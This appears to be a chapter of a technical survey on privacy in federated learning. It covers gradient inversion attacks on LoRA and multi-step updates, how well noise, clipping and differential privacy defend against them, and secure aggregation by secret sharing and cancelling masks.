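Training every parameter of a large model is too expensive for many clients. A popular alternative is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, in which the client keeps the pretrained model fixed and trains only a small addition to it. If W is a table of weights with d rows and d columns, the client uses

W + U · V

where U has d rows and r columns, and V has r rows and d columns. The client trains only U and V and sends only their changes to the server. The number r is the rank. For a layer with d = 768, W has 589,824 entries, but with r = 8, U and V together have only 12,288, about 2% as many.

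The smaller update also gives a curious server less information, because the gradient of V contains only r mixtures of the layer's inputs. In the example with two tokens, the server needed two different mixtures to find the plane. With a rank of 1, it would have only one mixture and could find only a line, which contains neither token.

Sami, Sen and Güler (2026) note in *MineGrad* that *DAGER* works on LoRA updates only if the number of tokens in the batch is no greater than the LoRA rank, which is typically between 1 and 64. Four sentences of 16 tokens each already total 64. *MineGrad* gets past this limit, but the server must first give users a pretrained model it has tampered with, which breaks the protocol.

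*Breaking the Privacy Promise* tests LoRA updates from ViT-Small, an image transformer that cuts an image into patches and treats them somewhat like words. Full training of this model exposes about 21 million gradient entries, while LoRA with a rank of 128 exposes about 3.5 million. In the main attack, the server adds extra trainable parameters to the model in advance. The paper also gives results for the ordinary model, where the server only observes. These results assume that the server knows the labels, and the main tests used a rank of 128.

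On the ordinary model, with one CIFAR-10 image and one training step, *GIAS* reached 15.8 dB and an SSIM of 0.34. *GradViT* and *APRIL*, two attacks that don't use an image generator, reached 15.0 and 12.8 dB, each with an SSIM of about 0.40. *GIAS* did worse on larger images, reaching 11.7 dB for faces and 9.0 dB for cars, no better than a grey rectangle. On a batch of four CIFAR-10 images, it reached only 12.1 dB.

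The failed reconstructions often contain recognisable patches in the wrong places. A transformer gets each patch's position from a table of position embeddings. In LoRA this table usually stays fixed, so the server receives no gradient for it. Without that gradient, many arrangements of the same patches produce almost the same update, much as inputs of 2 and 4 did in the toy model.

So far, LoRA seems to weaken passive attacks on images considerably. Relying on this would be risky, because a better prior might resolve the ambiguities that protect the images, and no attack in these tests was designed specifically for an unmodified LoRA model.

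### Several local steps

Gradient matching as described above requires a single gradient, which the server doesn't have in federated averaging. In the toy model, the average gradient over two steps was −9.6. The client never computed a gradient of −9.6, but that is the gradient at w = 1.8, between the starting value of 1 and the final value of 2.92.

*SME* (Zhu, Yao and Blaschko, 2023) builds on this idea. The server draws a straight line between the parameters it sent and the parameters it got back. It then searches for a point on the line and a batch of data whose gradient at that point matches the update. *NL-SME* replaces the line with an adjustable curve.

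If a model has a single parameter and its gradient changes smoothly, the gradient always equals the path's average at some point along the path. With millions of parameters, each entry may need a different point, so a single point generally can't match the whole update. Ghosh and Bhattacharya calculate the gradient at seven points along the curve and match their weighted average to the update. In a separate check, they gave the attacker the real data and every intermediate set of parameters. For 100 steps, the gradient at the best single point had a cosine distance of 0.024 from the true average gradient. Averaging the gradients at two points on a fitted curve reduced this to 0.008.

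Their server is passive and recovers the labels from the last layer's update. The clients trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-100 photos or on handwritten characters from FEMNIST, going through their data 20 times (100 steps) or 50 times (250 steps). These are the average PSNR scores in decibels:

| Attack | CIFAR-100, 100 steps | CIFAR-100, 250 steps | FEMNIST, 100 steps | FEMNIST, 250 steps |
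|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geiping and colleagues' attack from 2020 | 15.0 | 12.3 | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| *SME* | 21.9 | 18.3 | 22.3 | 21.4 |
| *NL-SME* | 25.8 | 20.3 | 24.1 | 23.1 |
| Ghosh and Bhattacharya | 26.5 | 23.2 | 25.3 | 24.4 |

The 2020 attack, which treats the update as a single gradient at the starting point, recovers hardly anything after 250 steps. The newest method still recovers the typical pixel value to within about 7% on photos and 6% on handwriting. Running *NL-SME* for seven times as long didn't close the gap, and its score after 250 steps fell slightly.

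All three path-based methods get worse when a client's batch covers fewer classes. The last layer's gradient then has a lower rank and carries less information. Batches with few classes may be common, because one person's photos or one clinic's patients tend to be alike. Ghosh and Bhattacharya's method beats *NL-SME* by about 0.8 dB with 100 classes and by 4.2 dB with ten, but they don't explain why all three methods decline so sharply.

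A model adapted with LoRA is harder to attack after several training steps. In *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, each client trained on 16 CIFAR-10 images for two to eight steps. On the ordinary model, the *GIAS* attack reached only about 11 dB, *APRIL* about 13.4 dB and *GradViT* about 14 dB.

### How realistic are the attacks?

The early attacks drew criticism because they often gave the server information it wouldn't normally have. *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2021) identifies two strong assumptions, that the server knows the labels and the batch-normalisation statistics. Geiping and colleagues' attack relied on both assumptions.

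Batch normalisation is a standard component of convolutional networks. During training, it subtracts each feature's average over the batch and divides by the feature's spread, so the output for one photo depends on the others in the batch. A server that knows these averages and spreads can normalise its guesses exactly as the client normalised the real photos, which makes the gradients much easier to match. But federated learning doesn't require clients to send these statistics. *CENSOR* (2025), which proposes a defence, reports that without such assumptions the attacks become much weaker and work only on low-resolution images.

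*Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* (2022) shows that a server can sometimes infer a batch's statistics from the running averages that networks with batch normalisation keep for use after training. Clients may return these averages with the other parameters, so the server can compare their values before and after training. For example, suppose the network computes each new running average from 90% of the old value and 10% of the batch's average. If the value goes from 2.0 to 2.3, the batch's average must have been (2.3 − 1.8) / 0.1 = 5. When a client trains for several steps, the server can only estimate the batch statistics, and errors in the estimates make the recovered images worse. The study still recovered images after clients had updated the statistics over full passes through their data, at least from clients that it classes as "high-risk".

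*Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* notes that successful attacks on medical images with active batch normalisation relied heavily on knowledge of what such scans look like, which doesn't transfer easily to ordinary photos. A client can therefore protect itself somewhat by keeping its running averages private. Transformers normalise each token or patch separately, so this objection doesn't apply to *TIGER*.

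Some newer attacks don't assume that the server knows the labels. The methods available in 2021 for inferring a batch's labels worked only if no two images had the same label. Ghosh and Bhattacharya's attack recovers the labels itself, and *TIGER* doesn't use them. Attacks on LoRA-adapted image models still assume that the server has them.

*Federated Learning Attacks Revisited* (Wainakh, Zimmer and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 48 papers on attacks against federated learning, including attacks that corrupt the model rather than recover data, and found at least one problem with the assumptions or evaluation in every paper. Some attacks worked only with a batch size of one or with an unusual distribution of data among the clients, and many tests used very simple datasets, simple models or few clients. Wainakh and colleagues object to claims such as "federated learning is fundamentally broken",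 but stress that they don't deny the risks.

A batch size of one can occur in practice. *CENSOR* points out that some clients have only one or a few training examples, and that they are especially exposed if they join in the first rounds. An attack with a low success rate across all clients could still recover these users' data.

The first rounds matter because a model's errors shrink as it learns, and the gradients shrink with them. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (Ren and Zhang, 2026) treats models with a tiny gradient for every example as nearly impossible to attack. But a well-trained model doesn't necessarily reach that state. Gemma was already extensively trained when Kalikman and colleagues attacked it, and *TIGER* still recovered 99% of the tokens. This is probably because nobody can predict most next words with certainty, so even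 an excellent language model makes sizeable errors on new text. The encoder test was more favourable to the attacker, because the researchers gave the passages random labels, which earlier training could not have taught the model to predict.

Some training methods randomly switch off neurons, which adds another unknown for the server. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* reviews work reporting that this isn't a reliable protection either, because the server can work out from a small batch's update which neurons were off.

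Newer attacks address most of these objections, but no single attack addresses all of them. *TIGER* uses modern language models and no labels, but it handles only a single step and at most 256 tokens. Ghosh and Bhattacharya handle 250 steps, but on small networks with images of about 30 × 30 pixels. It is still unknown how much a curious server could recover from a large model after many steps on a large batch. The trend since 2019 suggests that today's limits may not be permanent.

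### Adding noise to one client's update

A client can also alter its update before sending it, usually by adding random noise, limiting the length of the gradient (clipping), or sending only part of it or rounding it heavily (compression). These changes also make the update less accurate for training, so they are useful only if they stop the attack without degrading the model too much.

#### Noise on text gradients

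Kalikman and colleagues added random noise to each entry of Gemma's gradient. The table shows *TIGER*'s ROUGE-1 scores for passages of 16 tokens, with σ for the typical size of the noise:

| Passages in the batch | No noise | σ = 0.00001 | σ = 0.0001 | σ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 97% | 94% | 71% |
| 2 | 99% | 90% | 50% | 38% |
| 4 | 99% | 93% | 42% | 28% |
| 8 | 92% | 84% | 28% | 19% |

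*DAGER* scored zero at every noise level, so testing *DAGER* alone would have suggested that the smallest noise level was enough. Noise protects data better with larger batches and on encoders. With σ = 0.00001, *TIGER*'s score on EmbeddingGemma dropped from 91% to 48% for one passage and from 81% to 20% for four. A score of 20% means little, since *LAMP* reached 16% on the same batches of four.

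To measure how noise affects accuracy, Kalikman and colleagues added different amounts of it while fine-tuning Gemma on questions about fictional texts. Accuracy hardly changed until σ exceeded 0.01. They present this as evidence that the attack still works at harmless levels of noise, but the strongest noise they tested it against was ten times weaker than that. A client could apparently add much more noise than *TIGER* has been tested against without noticeably losing accuracy, at least on this task.

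#### Noise, clipping and pruning on image gradients

The choice of attack matters even more for images. Ren and Zhang tested several defences against five attacks on ResNet-18, a common convolutional network. They modified the network with an activation function that makes it easier to attack. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the SSIM of the reconstructions for two of the attacks. CI-Net is a newer attack that uses a generative network and works on large batches.

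| Defence | Model's accuracy | SSIM, attack from 2020 | SSIM, CI-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 0.47 | 0.99 |
| Sending only the largest 10% of entries | 89.7% | 0.04 | 0.85 |
| Clipping and noise, σ = 0.001 | 87.1% | 0.42 | 0.94 |
| Clipping and noise, σ = 0.004 | 85.1% | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| *NODE*, cosine similarity 0.2 | 90.3% | 0.03 | 0.24 |

Dropping 90% of the entries, known as pruning, looks like an excellent defence against the older attack but does little against CI-Net. Wang and Su likewise point to recent attacks that recover data from very sparse updates, because small entries are not necessarily the harmless ones. Noise does protect against CI-Net at the higher level, but it costs six percentage points of accuracy. (The values of σ in different studies aren't comparable, because they depend on the size of the gradients.)

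The last row, *NODE*, is Ren and Zhang's own proposal. It adds noise at right angles to the gradient and scales it to the gradient's length. A cosine similarity of 0.2 means the noise is almost five times as long as the gradient. They argue that keeping the noise at right angles preserves the direction in which the loss falls. But in a space with millions of dimensions, any random noise is almost at right angles to a given gradient, so the main benefit probably comes from the scaling. Noise of a fixed size overwhelms the gradient late in training, when the gradient is small, whereas *NODE*'s noise shrinks with it.

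On chest X-rays, *NODE* with a cosine similarity of 0.1 reduced CI-Net's SSIM from 0.95 to 0.06, and the model's accuracy fell from 91.2% to 89.3%. Ren and Zhang also show that the method can offer the same formal privacy guarantee as ordinary noise if no example's gradient is much longer than the average. This condition is hard to meet because unusual examples, which often need the most protection, tend to produce long gradients.

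Clipping alone offers little protection to a single example. It multiplies the whole gradient by one number, which changes its length but not its direction, and an attack based on cosine distance ignores length. The tests on LoRA-adapted ViT-Small in *Breaking the Privacy Promise* fit this explanation. With a curious server, an unmodified model and one image, clipping reduced the SSIM of *GIAS* reconstructions only from 0.34 to 0.30. Noise with σ = 0.01 reduced it to 0.23, and noise with σ = 0.1 to 0.04. Clipping is useful mainly because it limits how much one example can contribute, which determines how much noise is needed to hide it.

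#### The price of a formal guarantee

Differential privacy combines clipping and noise to give a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what a client sends. The parameter ε expresses this limit, with smaller values for stronger protection. Guo and colleagues compared three such methods with ε = 4, adding the protection before each update reached the server. The first column for each dataset gives the accuracy with 20 clients, and the second gives the SSIM of Geiping and colleagues' attack:

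| Method | EMNIST, accuracy | EMNIST, SSIM | CIFAR-10, accuracy | CIFAR-10, SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary federated averaging | 72.8% | 0.89 | 70.0% | 0.64 |
| DP-FedAvg | 35.1% | 0.30 | 29.1% | 0.27 |
| CENTAUR | 68.8% | 0.21 | 50.9% | 0.27 |
| PPSGD | 71.2% | 0.19 | 52.2% | 0.28 |

The best of these methods lowers accuracy by less than two percentage points on handwritten characters but by about 18 points on photos. DP-FedAvg, which adds noise to ordinary federated averaging, loses more than half the accuracy on both datasets.

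Some researchers try to avoid this drawback by adding noise more selectively. Wang and Su's method, for instance, adds noise only to the fine-grained components of the most important convolutional filters. The theory is that an attacker needs these components to reconstruct sharp images, while the model relies mostly on coarser patterns.

Guo and colleagues instead change what the client sends. Each client keeps its final layer and a list of numbers private, and shares only an auxiliary network that turns the list into the other layers' parameters. This lowered the SSIM on CIFAR-10 to 0.28. The models were also more accurate than with ordinary federated averaging in most tests, partly because each client's model adapts to its own data. However, Guo and colleagues tested the protection only against the attack from 2020. Pruning also looked safe against that attack, but CI-Net later recovered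 the images.

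## How can secret shares be added without revealing the secrets?

Adding enough noise to hide one client's update often makes the model less accurate. Secret sharing avoids this because it hides each update without changing the sum. Each client splits its update into random-looking pieces, called shares, and gives each share to a different holder. Each holder adds up the shares it received from all the clients, and the holders then combine only these totals to get the sum of the updates. An update is a long list of numbers, but a client splits each number the same way, so the examples below use a single number.

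### Additive sharing

The simplest method, additive sharing, splits a secret into random numbers that add up to it. The client draws all but one of the shares at random and chooses the last so that the total equals the secret. All calculations are modulo a prime p, which is 101 in these examples. To share the secret 5 among three holders, a client might draw 60 and 72. The third share must be 75, because 60 + 72 + 75 = 207, which is 5 modulo 101.

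Two holders who compare their shares learn nothing about the secret. If they hold 60 and 72, the secret could be 5 (if the third share is 75), 6 (if it is 76), or any other number from 0 to 100. The pair doesn't make any of these secrets more likely, because the client would have drawn it with the same probability whatever its secret was.

Cutting the secret itself into pieces would be much weaker than secret sharing. The textbook chapter *Secret Sharing* gives the example of a 500-bit secret cut into five 100-bit pieces, which would let each holder know a fifth of the secret.

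The drawback of additive sharing is that it needs every share. If one holder's computer fails, nobody can recover the secret.

### Shamir's scheme

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) solves this problem with polynomials. In the simplest case, where any two shares are enough, the client picks a random line whose height at x = 0 is the secret. For the secret 5, it might pick a slope of 7, which gives the line 5 + 7x. Holders 1, 2 and 3 get the line's heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 12, 19 and 26. Two points determine a line, so any two holders can work out its height at x = 0. For instance, holders 1 and 2 can see that the line rises by 7 between x = 1 and x = 2, so its height at x = 0 is 12 − 7 = 5.

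For a general threshold t, the client uses a polynomial with t − 1 random coefficients:

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₜ₋₁xᵗ⁻¹

The secret s is the constant term of the polynomial f, and holder i receives the share f(i). Any t shares determine f. To recover s, the holders multiply each share by a factor that depends only on which holders take part, then add the results. The factor for holder i is the product of j / (j − i) over all the other participating holders j. If holders 1 and 2 have shares 12 and 19, their factors are 2 and −1, and the secret is 2 × 12 − 19 = 5.

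The modulus has to be prime because this formula involves division. For holders 1 and 3, the factors are 3/2 and −1/2, which require dividing by 2. Modulo 101, dividing by 2 is the same as multiplying by 51, because 2 × 51 = 102, which equals 1 modulo 101. The factors become 52 and 50, and 52 × 12 + 50 × 26 = 1,924, which is again 5 modulo 101. Dividing by 2 would be impossible modulo 100, because no whole number times 2 equals 1 modulo 100.

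Shamir meant secret sharing to protect cryptographic keys. If a key is split into five shares with a threshold of three, its owner can lose any two shares and still recover the key, while a thief who steals two learns nothing about it. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet domain names, split a master key among seven people, any five of whom can restore it.

### Why t − 1 shares reveal nothing

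Suppose the threshold is 2 and holder 1 has the share 12. The holder knows that the secret plus the slope is 12 modulo 101. If the secret is 5, the slope must be 7, and if the secret is 50, the slope must be 63. Every possible secret fits with exactly one slope, and the client was equally likely to pick any slope.

Shamir's general proof works in the same way. Any t − 1 shares and a guess at the secret, placed at x = 0, make t points, and exactly one polynomial passes through them. Each guess gives a different polynomial, and the client was equally likely to choose any of them, so the shares fit all p possible secrets equally well. A holder may already have some idea of the secret, for example that most entries of an update are close to zero, but the shares don't make that idea more precise, even with more computing power.

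The proof depends on modular arithmetic. With ordinary whole numbers, holder 2 could tell that the secret is odd, because 19 is the secret plus twice the slope. Modulo 101, an even secret such as 6 also fits, with a slope of 57.

The client also has to draw new random coefficients each time it shares a secret. If it reused the slope 7 in the next round to share the secret 8, holder 1 would receive 15. Holder 1 could then subtract its earlier share, 12, and learn that the client's value had risen by 3.

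### Adding the shares

Now suppose three clients have the secrets 5, 12 and 9. Each draws its own random line and sends one share to each holder:

| | Holder 1 | Holder 2 | Holder 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First client, 5 + 7x | 12 | 19 | 26 |
| Second client, 12 + 3x | 15 | 18 | 21 |
| Third client, 9 + 10x | 19 | 29 | 39 |
| Sum, 26 + 20x | 46 | 66 | 86 |

Each holder adds up the shares in its column and publishes only the total. The three totals lie on the line 26 + 20x, and any two of them determine the line and its value at x = 0, which is 26. This is the sum of the secrets 5, 12 and 9, and nobody had to reconstruct any of them to get it.

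This works because of a property called the additive homomorphism, which means that sums of shares are shares of the sum. The proof is short. Let f and g be two clients' polynomials, with secrets s and s′:

f(x) + g(x) = (s + s′) + (a₁ + b₁)x + … + (aₜ₋₁ + bₜ₋₁)xᵗ⁻¹

The new polynomial, f + g, has the sum of the secrets as its constant term. Its degree is no higher than before, so t shares are still enough to recover the sum. Its value at x = i is f(i) + g(i), which holder i can calculate without contacting the others. This works for any number of clients, as long as they all use the same modulus, the same threshold, and the same position x for each holder.

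Additive shares have this property too. In a table like the one above, each row of shares adds up to one client's secret. Adding up the columns first doesn't change the grand total.

*Secret Sharing Homomorphisms* (Benaloh, 1987) described the property and proved that the published sums reveal nothing beyond the total. For example, holder 1 knows the shares 12, 15 and 19, and therefore their sum, 46. Once it learns that the total is 26, it can work out that the line is 26 + 20x and that the other two holders must have published 66 and 86, so it learns nothing new from seeing them. The same is true of any group of t − 1 holders.

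Benaloh wanted to use this for elections. Each voter splits a 1 for yes or a 0 for no into shares for several tellers, who add up the shares they receive and publish the sums. An earlier scheme by Benaloh and Yung produced no tally if one teller failed. With Shamir's scheme, the election needs only t tellers, and fewer than t dishonest tellers cannot learn how anyone voted.

Multiplying two shared secrets is harder than adding them because the product of two lines is a parabola, which two shares are not enough to determine. Holders can still multiply a shared secret by a number that everyone knows. Plain averaging needs only sums, so this limit doesn't affect it.

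#### How this differs from homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption also lets a server add clients' encrypted updates without decrypting them. Someone must have a key to decrypt the sum, and in the simplest version the same key can decrypt every individual update. The protection also depends on the difficulty of a mathematical problem, such as factoring large numbers.

Secret sharing needs no such key or assumption, but the clients have to trust that fewer than t holders will pool their shares. Ghavamipour, Zhao and Turkmen (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving, Dropout-Resilient Aggregation in Decentralized Learning*, note that the two approaches can overlap, because clients using homomorphic encryption sometimes split the key into shares.

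In practice, users also send the shares using ordinary encryption, because an eavesdropper who could read enough of them could rebuild the secret.

### When a share-holder disappears

If holder 3 fails before publishing its sum, holders 1 and 2 still have 46 and 66, and 2 × 46 − 66 = 26. If holder 2 fails instead, the remaining sums are 46 and 86. The line rises by 40 over two steps, or 20 per step, so its height at x = 0 is again 26. The clients don't have to resend anything in either case, whereas with additive sharing, losing one holder would make the whole round useless.

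The holders have to agree on which clients to include. Suppose the third client disconnects after sending a share to holder 1 but not to holder 2. If each holder adds all the shares it has received, they get 46 and 37. These give 2 × 46 − 37 = 55, which is neither the sum of all three secrets nor the sum of the first two. If both holders leave out the third client, they get 27 and 37, which give 2 × 27 − 37 = 17, the correct sum of 5 and 12.

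Tolerating lost holders weakens privacy, because any group that can calculate the total without the other holders can also rebuild a single client's secret. For example, holders 1 and 2 could combine the first client's shares, 12 and 19, to get the secret, 5. *Prio* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, 2017) states that if a system with s servers still works when k of them are missing, it can protect clients against at most s − k − 1 colluding servers. A five-server system can therefore withstand up to four colluding servers if it needs all five to work, but only two if it can work with two missing.

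### Turning an update into whole numbers

Before secret sharing, everyone must agree on a range of values and a scale factor. Each client clips every entry of its update to the range, say −1 to 1, so an entry of 1.8 becomes 1. This differs from clipping the length of a whole gradient, as in differential privacy. The client then multiplies each entry by the scale factor, say 1,000, rounds it, and weights the result by the client's number of examples.

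Suppose one client has 300 examples and an entry of 0.3172, and another has 100 examples and an entry of −0.1449. Multiplying the entries by 1,000 and rounding gives 317 and −145. Weighting them by the numbers of examples gives 95,100 and −14,500, and the second client represents its negative number as p − 14,500. The clients also share their numbers of examples as an extra entry, so the server learns two totals, 80,600 and 400. Dividing the first by 400 and then by 1,000 gives 0.2015. The exact weighted average is about 0.2017, so rounding caused an error of about 0.0002, which a larger scale factor would reduce.

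Scaling and weighting make the totals much larger, so the modulus must be large enough to hold them. If there are 1,000 clients and each client's weight is at most 500 examples, the total lies between −500 million and 500 million. The prime 1,000,000,007 is just large enough, and numbers below it fit into 30 bits, slightly less than the 32 bits of a standard floating-point number. A wider clipping range distorts fewer entries but needs a larger modulus, though doubling the range adds only one bit to each entry of each share.

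### Sharing an update among several servers

One way to use additive shares is to replace the single server with several servers run by different organisations. In Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh's Prio system, each client splits its data into additive shares and sends one to each server. Each server keeps a running total of the shares it receives. At the end, the servers publish their totals, and anyone can add them up to get the sum of the clients' data.

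As long as at least one server is honest, all the others can collude, even with many clients, and still learn only the total for the remaining clients. But the honest server has to be independent of the others. If one company runs every server, secret sharing protects the data from an intruder who breaks into some of them, but not from the company. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh suggest more independent arrangements, such as an app store and the app's developer each running a server, or a company working with an outside auditor or a non-profit.

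#### Checking values that nobody can see

A client could ruin the total by submitting an enormous number, and no server could detect this, because shares of a large number look just as random as shares of a small one. Prio therefore makes each client prove that its values are in the allowed range.

The client writes each value in binary and secret-shares the digits as well (1, 0 and 1 for the value 5). The servers then have to check two things. The first is that the digits match the value (1 × 4 + 0 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5). They can check this directly on their shares because it needs only additions and multiplications by known numbers.

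The second is that every digit is 0 or 1. This is true if each digit d satisfies d × (d − 1) = 0. But both factors are secret, and the servers can't multiply their shares in the same simple way.

So the client does the multiplications itself and proves that it did them correctly. It builds a polynomial f that passes through all the first factors and a polynomial g that passes through all the second factors. It multiplies them to get h and sends each server a share of h. The servers can calculate their own shares of f and g. They check that h is zero at the position of every digit and that it is the product of f and g.

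For the last check, the servers only need to compare h with f × g at one random point. If the client lied about a product, h differs from f × g, and two different polynomials can agree at only a limited number of points. The check still needs one multiplication of secrets, which the servers can do using random numbers that the client shared in advance. If the proof covers M multiplications, a cheating client passes with probability at most (2M + 1)/p. Most of Prio's tests used an 87-bit modulus, so even with 20 million multiplications this probability is below one in a billion billion.

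The proof doesn't stop a client from submitting a false value within the range. It also doesn't protect the result unless all the servers follow the protocol, since a dishonest server can publish a wrong total.

#### Costs and successors

Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh tested Prio mainly on statistics and simple regression models. For a survey with 434 yes-or-no questions, a client computed for 26 milliseconds, and five servers around the world processed each submission in less than 2 milliseconds on average. Model updates are much longer than these survey responses. A Samsung Galaxy S III phone took about one second to prepare 1,000 four-bit numbers. At that rate, an update for the small handwriting network with 199,210 parameters would take about three and a half minutes, and real updates usually need more than four bits per entry. A newer phone would be faster, but large models have millions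 or billions of parameters.

*Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (Barnes, Cook and colleagues, 2026) specifies Prio3, a newer version of Prio with more efficient proofs. This proposed internet specification was still under revision in August 2026. The servers add their shares as in Prio, and a separate collector combines their totals. One variant adds whole vectors, as federated learning requires. A recent change halved the number of digits a client has to share for the range check.

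### Sharing an update among the clients

If no independent servers are available, the clients can hold one another's shares. Stevens, Near and Skalka (2022), in *Secret Sharing Sharing For Highly Scalable Secure Aggregation*, describe the basic protocol:

1. Each client splits its update with Shamir's scheme and sends one share to every other client, keeping one for itself.
2. Each client adds up the shares it holds and publishes the result.
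3. Anyone with t of these results rebuilds the sum of the updates.

In ordinary federated learning, the clients would send their results to the server, which would do the last step. Ghavamipour and colleagues use the protocol without a server and set the threshold at just over half the clients. With 100 clients, the threshold is 51, so up to 49 can disappear after sending their shares, and up to 50 can collude without being able to rebuild anyone else's update. In the version with a server, the server could join the colluding clients without changing this limit, because it receives only sums of shares.

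Phones have to send these shares through the server, so each phone encrypts every share for the phone that will receive it. If the server could decrypt the shares, it could rebuild every update.

#### Why there is so much traffic

The main problem is the amount of data, because every client has to send every other client a share with as many entries as the update itself. An update with a million four-byte entries takes up 4 MB. In plain federated learning, each of 100 clients uploads 4 MB. With secret sharing, each client uploads 99 shares and one sum, about 400 MB in total, and downloads 99 shares from the others. With 1,000 clients, the upload grows to 4 GB per client in every round.

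Making the shares shorter would weaken the protection. If t − 1 holders pooled their shares, and another holder's share were one bit shorter than the secret, they could try every possible value of that share and see which secret each one gives. The share has only half as many possible values as the secret, so they could rule out at least half of the possible secrets.

Clients can upload less if they accept somewhat weaker guarantees. One way is to generate the random shares from seeds, which are short random numbers that a computer can expand into long lists of random-looking ones. In additive sharing, all the shares but one are purely random, so the client can send a seed in place of each of them. With five servers, this reduces the upload from 20 MB to slightly more than 4 MB. The guarantee is weaker because an attacker with unlimited computing power could try every seed, but with the usual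 128-bit seeds this is far beyond any real computer. Masks that cancel also rely on seeds.

Seeds help less with Shamir's scheme. The client can choose only t − 1 shares at random, because these and the secret determine the rest. With 100 clients and a threshold of t = 51, the client still has to send half of the shares in full.

Another option is packed sharing, which both Stevens and colleagues and Ghavamipour and colleagues use. The client hides several entries in one polynomial, at different values of x. Packing ten entries together makes each share a tenth as long, but the polynomial needs a higher degree. To stay safe against 50 colluding clients, the protocol then needs 60 shares to recover the sum instead of 51, and groups of 51 to 59 clients can learn something, but not everything, about the updates.

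For the 4 MB update, the options compare as follows:

| Method | Upload per client | Holders needed for the sum | Colluding holders who learn nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five servers, additive sharing | 20 MB | 5 | up to 4 |
| Five servers, additive sharing with seeds | just over 4 MB | 5 | up to 4 |
| Five servers, Shamir's scheme | 20 MB | 3 | up to 2 |
| 100 clients, Shamir's scheme | 400 MB | 51 | up to 50 |
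| 100 clients, ten entries packed together | 40 MB | 60 | up to 50 |

Clients could also exchange shares only within small groups, but the server would then learn each group's sum, which reveals more about the group's members than the sum of all clients' updates does. To prevent this, Stevens and colleagues have each client first split its update into at least two shares. The client takes each share to a different group, which splits it again and adds it to the other members' shares. Each group's sum then looks random, and the server can get the total only by combining the results from all the groups.

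With this method, 100 million clients could add vectors with 100 entries while each client communicated with only 350 others, even if 5% of the clients were corrupt and 5% dropped out. The protection is no longer certain, but Stevens and colleagues put the chance of failure at about one in a trillion. The method suits short vectors best, because a client sending 350 unpacked shares of the 4 MB update would have to upload 1.4 GB.

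## How do masks that cancel hide long updates?

With secret sharing, a round with 1,000 phones and a million-entry update takes gigabytes of traffic per phone, because every share is as long as the update. Bonawitz and colleagues wanted a protocol that would at most double the traffic of plain federated learning. In their design, each phone hides its update with random numbers and sends it once, to the server. The random numbers cancel when the server adds up the messages.

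### Three clients and three masks

Each pair of clients agrees on a random number, called a pairwise mask, that nobody else knows. The lower-numbered client adds the mask to its update, and the higher-numbered client subtracts it.

Suppose three clients have the updates 5, 12 and 9 and calculate modulo 100. Clients 1 and 2 share the mask 40, clients 1 and 3 share 71, and clients 2 and 3 share 18:

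| | Update | Masks | Total | Message to the server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client 1 | 5 | + 40 + 71 | 116 | 16 |
| Client 2 | 12 | − 40 + 18 | −10 | 90 |
| Client 3 | 9 | − 71 − 18 | −80 | 20 |

The server adds 16, 90 and 20 to get 126, or 26 modulo 100, which is the sum of the three updates. The server doesn't have to remove the masks, because each one is added once and subtracted once.

In general, if mᵢⱼ is the mask that clients i and j share, client i sends

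yᵢ = xᵢ + (sum of mᵢⱼ over all j > i) − (sum of mⱼᵢ over all j < i), modulo R

For a real update, xᵢ and the masks are lists of the same length, and the client does this for every entry. The modulus doesn't have to be prime, because nobody needs to divide. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026), which applies the method to recordings of brain activity, uses 2³². This is convenient because ordinary 32-bit arithmetic already wraps around at that number.

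### Why the messages reveal only the sum

Bonawitz and colleagues state the central property as a lemma. If the masks are uniformly random, the messages are also uniformly random, except that they add up to the sum of the updates.

Client 3 shares the mask 71 with client 1 and the mask 18 with client 2, and neither mask appears in any other message. Each of these masks was equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, so the messages from clients 1 and 2 are independent random numbers, whatever the updates were. Client 3's message is then the number that brings the total to 26. The same argument works for any number of clients, because the last client shares a separate mask with each of the others.

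The messages therefore fit many other updates equally well. If the updates had been 20, 1 and 5, the masks 0, 96 and 89 would have produced the same messages, 16, 90 and 20. For any three updates that add up to 26, exactly 100 of the million possible combinations of masks give these messages.

If client 3 colludes with the server and reveals its two masks, the server can subtract 71 from client 1's message and 18 from client 2's, but the mask of 40 still hides both clients' updates. The colluders learn only that these two updates add up to 17, which they could have calculated by subtracting client 3's own update of 9 from the total of 26. If client 2 also colludes, nothing can protect client 1, because the colluders can subtract the updates of clients 2 and 3 from the total.

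#### The dining cryptographers

The idea goes back to *The Dining Cryptographers Problem* (Chaum, 1988). Three cryptographers at a restaurant learn that someone has arranged to pay their bill. They want to find out whether it was one of them or the National Security Agency, without exposing a colleague who paid. Each pair flips a coin that only those two can see. Each cryptographer then announces whether the two coins he sees are the same or different, except that a cryptographer who paid announces the opposite. If the number of "different" announcements is odd, one of the three paid.

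The coins are pairwise masks modulo 2, where adding and subtracting are the same operation. The cryptographer who paid has an input of 1 and the others have 0. Chaum proved that the announcements reveal only whether the sum of the inputs is odd or even, which is the lemma for R = 2. The proof holds even if some pairs don't share a coin, as long as a chain of coins unknown to the attacker connects the honest participants.

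### Agreeing on a seed through the server

Masks as long as the update would bring back the original problem, because the clients would have to send them to one another. With 1,000 clients and a 4 MB update, if one client in each pair chose the mask and sent it to the other, a client would send about 2 GB of masks on average. Chaum suggested that each pair could exchange an optical disk with enough random bits for years of typing, but this is hardly practical for phones that train together for only one round.

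Chaum also suggested agreeing on a short key and expanding it. Bonawitz and colleagues do this, so each pair of phones needs to agree only on a seed. But phones can't contact each other directly, and if one sent the seed through the server, the server could calculate the mask.

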